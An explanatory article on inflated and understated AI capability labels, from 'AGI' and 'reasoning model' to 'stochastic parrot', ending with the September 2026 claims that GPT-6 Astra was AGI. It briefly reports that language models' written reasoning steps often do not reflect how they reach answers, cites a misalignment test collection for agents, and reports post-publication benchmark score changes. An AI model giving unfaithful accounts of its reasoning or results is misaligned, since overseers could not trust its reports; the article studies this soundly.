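# Inflated AI capability labels and their effects on forecasts, policy and public belief

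## What is a capability label, and when is it inflated?

A capability label is a word or short phrase used to describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The best known is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most mental work, although definitions conflict. "Reasoning model" and "agent" are newer. Companies use these labels in product announcements, researchers use them in paper titles, and journalists and officials repeat them. Most people who read or hear a label never see the test results behind it.

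A label is inflated when it leads its audience to expect more than the evidence about the system supports, and understated when it leads them to expect less. Either kind of label can lead a school, a ministry or an investor to plan badly.

### From a score to a belief

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish four things: the score a system earned on one particular set of tasks, the ability that testers take the score to show, the label they give that ability, and what a listener infers from the label.

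*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives an example that shows all four. Researchers compare language systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and they tend to name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, as with the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 the best systems had outscored the people researchers had tested, who were typically workers recruited online. One headline then read "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The scores were real, but Mitchell objects to what was concluded from them, because the benchmarks cover very limited versions of reading and understanding, and many contain statistical patterns that let a machine pick the right answer without the skill.

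Sometimes the benchmark score behind a capability label is itself questionable. OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, but Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* points out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had access to the test data. Even a sound score can be a poor sign of the ability it is taken to show. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, but Mitchell, in an interview for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, warned against assuming the same of a machine with a similar score.

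The linguist Emily Bender, in her encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), questions even the word "capabilities". She argues that it extrapolates from finite sets of questions, and that such claims lack support until somebody has a theory of how the system produces its answers. That is a strict requirement, because a long record of success on varied and unfamiliar tasks is evidence of an ability even when nobody can explain the mechanism, though one benchmark does not provide such a record.

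### Where "AGI" came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, made the first known use of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a little-noticed conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. Systems qualified if they could replace people, whether or not they were conscious.

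The term in use today was coined separately, around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for something better and that Shane Legg, a former colleague, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The name suited researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as playing chess, as IBM's Deep Blue did. It also slighted everyone who worked on those tasks, and Joanna Bryson, who was in AI research at the time, described it to Scientific American as "a pejorative". Goertzel likes the term well enough but concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and that "intelligence" has no clear meaning outside abstract mathematics.

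Companies then adopted the term. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Legg put it on the front page of the first business plan of DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010, and OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2023, according to reporting that Kahn cites, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined it as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Common definitions had meanwhile stopped including physical work, because robots still struggled to handle objects. AGI has therefore meant a machine that could run a mine, one that could do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, and one that could generate a set amount of profit.

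"Proto-AGI" is an informal term, used more in commentary than in research, for a system said to be an early or partial form of AGI. In September 2026, the day after OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model, Bauschard (2026) called it "Proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter on education, because it might mark the beginning of an AGI era but did not prove that AGI had arrived. Microsoft researchers had similarly written in 2023 that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

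The prefix in "proto-AGI" assumes that the system is on a path to AGI, even though it sounds modest. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this assumption the "first-step fallacy", and Mitchell repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The analogy shows that calling a system "proto-AGI" involves two claims, though it doesn't show that present systems won't lead to AGI. One claim is about what the system can do now and the other is about where the technology is going, and test results are mostly evidence about the first.

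### McDermott's warning

Complaints about names are almost as old as the field. Bender regards "artificial intelligence" itself as a marketing term from the start, first used in the grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College to cover a mixed set of research problems. Some researchers at the time preferred "complex information processing".

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the classic argument against inflated names that programmers give to parts of their own programs. Suppose a researcher calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The computer would run the loop the same way under any other name, so the name is no evidence of understanding. By using it, the researcher assumes what he set out to establish and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". In a passage that Mitchell quotes, McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher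 could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics", which Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains as names for what one would like a program to do, rather than for what it does.

The renaming trick works for products as well as code. We can call a "reasoning model" G0034 instead, list its test results, and ask what a sensible person would expect of it. Any expectation that disappears with the old name came from the word. Some words are especially hard to strip away because they have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one, and the speaker benefits from both. Using words this way is called strategic polysemy.

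McDermott's argument shows only that a name doesn't prove a program has an ability; G0034 might still turn out to understand. McDermott also didn't think AI researchers were unusually foolish. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) ends by supposing that other fields have equally bad faults, and according to Paine, McDermott admits to making some of the mistakes ridiculed there.

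### Four ways a label outruns the evidence

The most common way to inflate a capability label is to treat success on one test as a general ability. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet released in 2019. The solver sees a few grids of coloured squares, works out the hidden rule that transforms them, and applies it to a new grid. When o3 scored much higher than earlier models, some researchers saw a breakthrough in AGI. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News, "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." A model with enough computing power could also generate many candidate grids and choose the best fit without grasping the rule. The benchmark's name makes it easier to mistake a high score for evidence of AGI.

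A label can also credit a model with what it achieves only in combination with other software. This software, called a harness, gives the model memory, tools and instructions during a task or test. The latest version of Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests a system on unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A buyer without the adapter who reads only that "Astra scores 99.9%" will expect too much. The lower score also comes from a model in a harness, so it doesn't measure the model alone, and it would mislead a buyer whose software does preserve the reasoning state.

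Verbs are a large part of how descriptions of a system's performance come to suggest a human-like mind. An IBM executive said that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. David Silver, who led the research on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, said that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of one match. AlphaGo calculates an estimate of its chance of winning, and "thought" describes that number as a state of mind. Mitchell disputes the defence that such talk is harmless shorthand because the scientists involved know that Watson does not read as people do. She argues that the public and the press do not share that knowledge, and that the shorthand can influence the experts' own thinking without their noticing.

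Lastly, repetition can make a claim that uses an undefined term look like a fact. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as AI that could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion, and asked Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, how soon that might happen. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company need not stay that valuable, and later in the conversation said there was zero chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia. Few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition, as Kahn notes, but enthusiasts on social media spread Huang's claim. Without Fridman's question, "we've achieved AGI" reads like a research finding. When Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made similar remarks about Astra that September, neither gave a definition or a test.

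### Labels that promise too little

"Autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" are capability labels too, and the same test applies. Both refer to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a 2022 tweet, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender reads the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined Altman's claims to be creating artificial intelligence.

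A label is understated when it leads people to expect less than the system can do, even if it describes the mechanism well. "Autocomplete" is close to correct as a description of how the text is produced, but someone who knows autocomplete from a phone expects a plausible next word and would be unprepared for a system that solves open mathematical problems. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that OpenAI announced on August 1, 2026 that an internal model had solved ten such problems, and that the company published proofs a computer can check step by step.

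Defenders of "stochastic parrot" can reply that the phrase concerns meaning. In Bender's view, observers see "reasoning" in what is only a model of how word forms are distributed in text. A checked proof does not refute that view, nor does it show that the model has a mind. But many people who hear "parrot" will conclude that the system can only repeat what it has read, which is a false belief about its performance.

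Selective evidence can understate a capability as well as inflate it. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, observes that sceptics like to point to AI's weakest performances, such as a model's failure to count the r's in "strawberry". It argues that the strongest performances are a better guide to AI's potential to change society, because people can choose to use the systems for what they do best. This argument works for users who know what the systems do best, but someone who cannot tell in advance which easy-looking tasks a model will fail also needs to hear about its weaknesses.

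### Hype, definitions and audiences

"Hype" is a looser word than "inflation". CFG reviewed the literature and talked to experts in the European Union, and found no shared meaning for it. Some people meant start-ups whose valuations outpaced their profits. Others meant organisations that put the AI label on work in which AI plays little part, or forecasts that ran ahead of the technology. One scholarly definition covers any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support; another treats hype as a collective state of anticipation that promotion creates. It is clearer to keep "hype" for the collective state and "inflation" for the individual label, because either can occur without the other.

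Calling a label inflated means comparing what people expect from it with the evidence, and what they expect depends on what they take the word to mean. For "AGI", the choice of definition can decide whether the label is inflated. ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI" on a graded scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, had an AGI score of 57% under a later framework from Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and on that view no test result could justify the label. If a speaker gives no definition, the label can still be inflated, because listeners will supply their own. But a critic who calls it inflated then has to say which definition the listeners probably had in mind.

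Whether a label is inflated can also depend on the audience. Most AI researchers treat AGI and superintelligence, an AI smarter than all humans combined, as separate milestones, but Kahn observes that the public often blurs the two. The claim "We are close to AGI" may therefore be inflated on the evening news even if it is measured among engineers.

The evidence for a capability label can also change over time. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems immediately objected that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and OpenAI deleted the post, according to Huxiu. Ten months later the company made nearly the same announcement about a newer model, this time with proofs that a machine could check.

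## Do "reasoning" and "agent" describe what the systems do?

Unlike "AGI", the labels "reasoning model" and "agent" have fairly definite technical meanings. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results until a task ends. Both words also have much older everyday meanings, and someone who knows only those will expect a reasoning model to work things out and an agent to act on its own initiative. Whether those expectations are too high depends partly on how the systems work.

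### Writing out the steps

The word "reasoning" became popular again among AI researchers through a way of phrasing questions. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on arithmetic word problems in two formats. Both begin with a few sample questions and answers, but the standard format gives bare answers, while the "chain-of-thought" format includes the working. One sample explains that Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, now has 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the samples had bare answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

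The model was the same in both attempts. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, so once the model has written "3" it can use that number in the next sum. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. On one-step problems, scores rose very little or fell. The technique helped only very large models. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without them.

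Wei and colleagues tested whether the steps helped only by giving the model more time to compute. They had it write a row of dots before the answer instead, which made almost no difference. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help much either. They also read 50 chains from one model that had ended in correct answers, and found that 48 were logically sound. These results give some support to the word "reasoning", since both the content and the position of the steps seemed to matter. Yet in their discussion, Wei and colleagues say that imitating human thought "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", and they leave the question open. Their title, which many more people will have seen, implies that it is.

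### Rewarding the right answer

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out steps without being shown worked examples, because developers have trained them to. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which argues against calling this text "thinking", explains the training using R1 as an example. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes a long stretch of text followed by an answer, which the program marks right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model so that texts ending in right answers become more likely and texts ending in wrong ones less likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through rewards rather than by copying examples.

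The reward usually depends on the answer alone. A model that reaches the right answer through mistaken steps gets the same reward as one whose steps are correct, and nothing requires the steps to be readable. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its steps. DeepSeek then trained it further on carefully selected English text, which made the steps easier to read but, according to Kambhampati and colleagues, the answers less accurate.

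The steps also grew longer during training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the growth to the training procedure, which spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens in a text. They argue that this favours long texts whether or not the extra length is useful, so a longer text doesn't necessarily reflect more reasoning.

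### One turn of an agent's loop

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that also comes up in the dispute over "reasoning", is a convenient example of an agent's task. Disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ - 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255.

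*Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a collection of test cases for agents, includes an eight-disk version of the puzzle. The model receives the rules and two tools, one for running commands on a computer and one for ending the task. It has at most 20 steps, and the program accepts up to 25 moves per command.

The software around the model is called the harness. Each turn begins when the harness sends the model the instructions and a record of everything so far. The model writes a command, for instance one that lists the next 25 moves. The harness finds the command in the model's text, runs it, adds the puzzle program's reply to the record, and sends the longer record back to the model. This continues until the model uses the tool for ending the task or runs out of steps. The shortest solution needs 11 commands, which leaves nine steps for looking at the position, correcting mistakes and ending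 the task.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe "agentic AI" as a loop of this kind and see little new in it except the name, since engineers have long built planning loops and automatic controllers. They are right about the loop, but the model writes the commands, not the engineer who built the loop. In the Hanoi task, the model could list the moves itself or write a short program to generate them, and the harness would run either, so the model had a wider choice of actions than a thermostat has.

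*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the habit of treating AI systems as human, uses the more modest term "agentic tool". It means a system that pursues goals people have set, with some freedom in how it acts but without human-like intentions or moral responsibility. The Hanoi solver fits that description. Systems vary in how much freedom they have, and a chatbot with no loop is not an agent in this sense, even if its seller calls it one.

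### Glosslighting

LaCroix and colleagues are concerned with strategic polysemy, where a speaker gains from the ambiguity of a word with several related meanings. Such words are usually harmless. They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for the form of strategic polysemy they find in AI. A speaker uses a technically redefined word that still brings its familiar meaning to mind, and can retreat to the technical definition if anyone objects.

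LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to mean that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions reward it, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. An engineer may sincerely use "agent" in its narrow sense, a press officer may repeat the word, and a journalist may take it in the everyday sense. The company still benefits from the coverage. LaCroix and colleagues compare this to political code words that people repeat without knowing what the words signal. They also say that scare quotes and footnotes don't excuse a researcher who knows how the public will read the word.

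If the charge doesn't require intent, a critic can make it without guessing at anyone's motives. But it may then be too easy to make, because technical terms often come from ordinary language and somebody usually benefits when a field becomes popular. It would be fairer to check whether a particular speaker offered the broad meaning to an audience likely to accept it, gained something by doing so, and could claim a narrow meaning if challenged.

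Of the two terms, "agent" comes closer to describing what the systems do. Google, which sells AI agents, has described them as software that can "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users", with reasoning, planning and some autonomy to decide and learn. This is close to the everyday meaning of the word. Headlines such as "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" followed soon after Google's heavily promoted launch in 2025. But LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that "agent" also has a long and respectable history as a technical term. In robotics it means something that selects actions in response to its surroundings, and a robotics paper that uses it that way does not benefit from confusion with the everyday meaning.

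The case against "reasoning" is weaker, though still fairly good. Wei and colleagues used the broad meaning in their title but the narrow one in their discussion. OpenAI and DeepSeek then adopted the word in their technical reports. Nobody has shown that a plainer title would have attracted fewer readers, so the benefit of using the word remains unmeasured. "Introspection" follows a similar pattern. Researchers use it when a model reports facts about itself that another model could not work out, and one group stated in a footnote that such words do not imply equivalence with humans.

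"Hallucination" is a poor example of a label that helps sell AI products, because it describes a fault. Computer scientists were already using the word in 1982 for a program's complete misreadings of a text. The metaphor may well be bad, because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and has briefly lost touch with it. "Alignment" could let developers suggest moral assurance while promising only a narrow technical measure, though LaCroix and colleagues don't name a developer who did this. "Language model" and "attention", which is a mathematical operation inside these models, look like ordinary technical vocabulary.

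LaCroix and colleagues also suggest literal replacements, such as "multi-step pattern completion over learned representations" and "heuristic search" for "reasoning". Calling it pattern completion is a disputed claim about what the systems are doing, even though the term sounds neutral. The term could also understate their abilities, if readers conclude that a pattern-completer can't solve anything new.

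### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known criticism of the word "reasoning", *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Because models may have seen the questions in mathematical benchmarks during training, the paper tested them on four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping checkers, stacking blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat. It mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

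On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On harder ones the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size both scored zero, and in the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, yet it went wrong after about four moves in a river crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few river crossings of that size because they are rare on the web.

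*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days and was largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. The river crossings with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people, yet the models received a zero for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models had stopped early and written that the full list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for a firm statistical result.

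The objection about the boat was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues limited their revised analysis to fewer than six pairs. They pointed out that most models had failed at three. The argument about length is much weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for at least 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of tokens.

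The 15-disk program is harder to judge. It shows that the models can state the method, but the method is famous and probably appears many times in their training data. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself, and they compare using a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand. Ruling out programs is reasonable for that test, but a program is the better answer for someone who just needs the puzzle solved.

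*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tried to settle the matter by testing another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Tower of Hanoi, with ten trials per setting. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for only a few moves, to keep the answers short. Gemini still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

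The early failure on river crossings, unlike the one on the Tower of Hanoi, did not recur in Gemini, another model from the same year. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four and had little trouble with boats for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for their three-pair puzzle. The hard cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

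That failure may be less dramatic than the word "collapse" suggests, because the success rate on whole puzzles can fall steeply while accuracy on each move stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in about 73% of attempts. Its success rate falls to about 8% with eight disks and to roughly 1 in 30,000 with ten.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that one model still failed after they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This rules out bad luck, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes. However, a steady error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, and, oddly, the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

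Shojaee and colleagues call the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" in their limitations section, but their title is much less careful. Three years earlier, Wei and colleagues also put a strong claim in the title and the reservation in the text. The newer title differs in that it errs towards understating what the systems can do.

### Do the written steps show the computation?

The puzzle experiments mostly graded answers. Kambhampati and colleagues focus more on the text that comes before the answer, which companies and researchers call "thinking" or a "reasoning trace". They don't deny that writing this text improves results, but they object that readers treat it as a view of how the model reached its answer, which it may not be.

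The best evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) comes from small models trained on mazes, each paired with the search record of a standard path-finding program and the correct path. These records follow strict rules, so a computer can check whether a record written by a model is valid and leads to the path the model gives. Valid records were only loosely correlated with correct paths. The researchers then trained other models with each maze paired with the search record of a different maze. Models trained entirely on these swapped records found paths as well as the normal models or better, although the records they wrote were mostly invalid. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed normal and swapped records, so consistency in the training data seems to have mattered more than whether the records matched their mazes.

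The length of a model's reasoning record was also a poor guide to how hard the problem was. When given an empty grid, where the path is obvious, one model trained on complicated mazes often wrote very long records and still failed to find it.

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe tests on existing language models, which are closer to commercial systems than small maze-solvers are. Researchers trained these models further on questions they could break into checkable parts. Many correct answers came after incorrect steps, and models trained on incorrect steps paired with correct answers even outscored those trained on correct steps. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a major AI company's finding that reasoning models' answers don't always follow from the steps the models write.

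This seems to contradict the earlier experiment with the row of dots, where only meaningful steps helped. But Wei and colleagues only changed the prompt given to existing models, while the maze researchers trained models on the odd records, which gave the models a chance to adapt. There is also some sign that the steps help larger models find answers. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Shojaee and colleagues found that wrong solutions tended to appear in Claude's text before correct ones, as one would expect if the writing were part of a search.

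The fair conclusion is that the steps only sometimes affect the answer, and that readers can't tell when they do from how sensible they sound. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that people may be able to interpret some passages as reasoning, but warn that the resemblance may be accidental and advise users to check the answer rather than rely on the steps. In one of their studies, people who saw the steps or a summary of them became more willing to accept wrong answers. Most users see only a summary, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the full text of their main models' steps.

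### Performance

All of this evidence about "reasoning" comes from models of 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, an internal OpenAI model provided a different kind of evidence by solving ten open mathematical problems with computer-checkable proofs. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however thoughtful the text sounds. The model also could not have copied the solutions from the literature, as GPT-5 had in effect done the year before, because the problems were still open.

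If "reasoning" means producing a long, valid argument for something nobody had proved, the best systems do it. The Apple team suggested in 2025 that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Their results still hold for the models they tested, but their guess about the future now looks wrong. "Pattern completion" may be a defensible account of the mechanism, but few people who heard that description would have expected the proofs.

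### Process

The proofs are much weaker evidence of how the model found them. A proof is the final answer, and the objection from Kambhampati and colleagues concerns the text before it. A model could in principle write pages of confused text and still arrive at a valid proof, much as the maze models found good paths after writing search records for other mazes.

Models can still have orderly internal processes. Freire and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board without ever being asked to write one down, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues still think the evidence for human-like reasoning is insufficient, partly because models often fail to carry a skill over to unfamiliar problems. That is a sensible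 position on human-like reasoning, but whether the internal process counts as "reasoning" in some other sense is still an open question, and the steps a model writes out won't settle it.

Part of what "agent" describes is easy to confirm, because anyone with access to the harness can see the model call a tool and receive a result. It is harder to tell whether the model uses the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that can call tools while answering questions about images, across five benchmarks. Some models called a tool but answered without using what it returned. Others used the result but called tools with little sign of a plan. Average scores rose, but most of the gain came from a minority of cases with well-judged tool use. A system that makes many tool calls can therefore look more like an agent than it is.

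### Reliability

A buyer can't tell from the words "reasoning" or "agent" how often a system succeeds. The published proofs don't show this either, since a checker can reject any number of failed attempts and readers see only the one that worked. The success rate hardly matters in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough. But an agent that handles invoices may have no checker, and every mistake costs money.

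Reliability also depends on the system built around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that leading language models usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five or six disks but almost never with many more, because small errors pile up. The paper also describes MAKER, a system of language models that completed a task of more than a million steps, about as many as twenty disks require, without an error.

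## Was the September 2026 claim that AGI had arrived inflated?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within three days, the company's president and the head of its main chip supplier had said that AGI was here, although OpenAI's chief executive had just dismissed the term. Detailed test results for Astra came out on its release day, so we can check the claim against definitions of AGI that others had already written.

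### What the executives said

Altman spoke first, in an interview with the podcast *Sources* released on September 1. He called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), though 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) reports that he stopped just short of using the second phrase. Yet Axios (2026) reported that, at a preview of Astra for important customers, Altman said he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

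Brockman went further at the press briefing on September 3. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that in a few years people might look back on this model as the creation of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

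Brockman was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and does not call it AGI.

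On September 6 Huang posted, without hedging, that it had taken only four years to get from ChatGPT to o1 to Astra, and that "AGI has arrived". He also mentioned the Nvidia systems that had trained Astra and the chips coming next. As 吴 points out, this implies that huge amounts of computing power produced the leap and that customers should keep buying more. Huang's interest in selling chips makes his word alone poor evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

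### What the tests measured

Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to explore, learn how the game works, choose a goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require no specialist knowledge. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play them. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished.

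ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's two scores came from different setups. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, at a cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapter, which keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

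A good argument for the higher score is that the human players could remember what they had just been thinking, so a model that keeps its reasoning is easier to compare with them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the adapter also uses documented features that any developer can call. But the same article reports that a harness built by Nvidia enabled Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, to clear every level. If clearing ARC-AGI-3 were enough for AGI, Opus 5 would qualify as well. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists near-perfect scores from November 2026 for newer models from other companies: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

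A fair comparison between models uses the same harness for each. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Other tests gave a more mixed picture. Apart from Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the figures below are the ones OpenAI published at the launch.

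| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematical problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
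| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and a program can check its answers. AutomationBench is closer to everyday office work. 吴 concludes that Astra does very well when the rules are clear and the answer is checkable, but often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague. ARC-AGI-3 complicates this conclusion because its goals are hidden too. Unlike most office work, though, its games have a definite end and always respond to the same action in the same way.

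Journalists at Fortune compared saved copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five scores after publishing them, The Next Web reports. For instance, OpenAI first listed the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as 87.8%, then as 78%, and finally as 83%. Two Stanford researchers called the practice "benchmaxxing", while a specialist at Snorkel AI said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. None of the changes affected Astra's own scores in the table, so they matter more for assessing its lead over other models than for assessing what it could do.

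Astra did not lead on every measure. OpenAI's own announcement listed it at 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, against 65.7 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anyone who measures generality by a broad average would have to explain why AGI arrived with Astra and not with Fable 5.1.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize had the most impressive evidence and a benchmark with "AGI" in its name, but it explicitly said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are closed and predictable and leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

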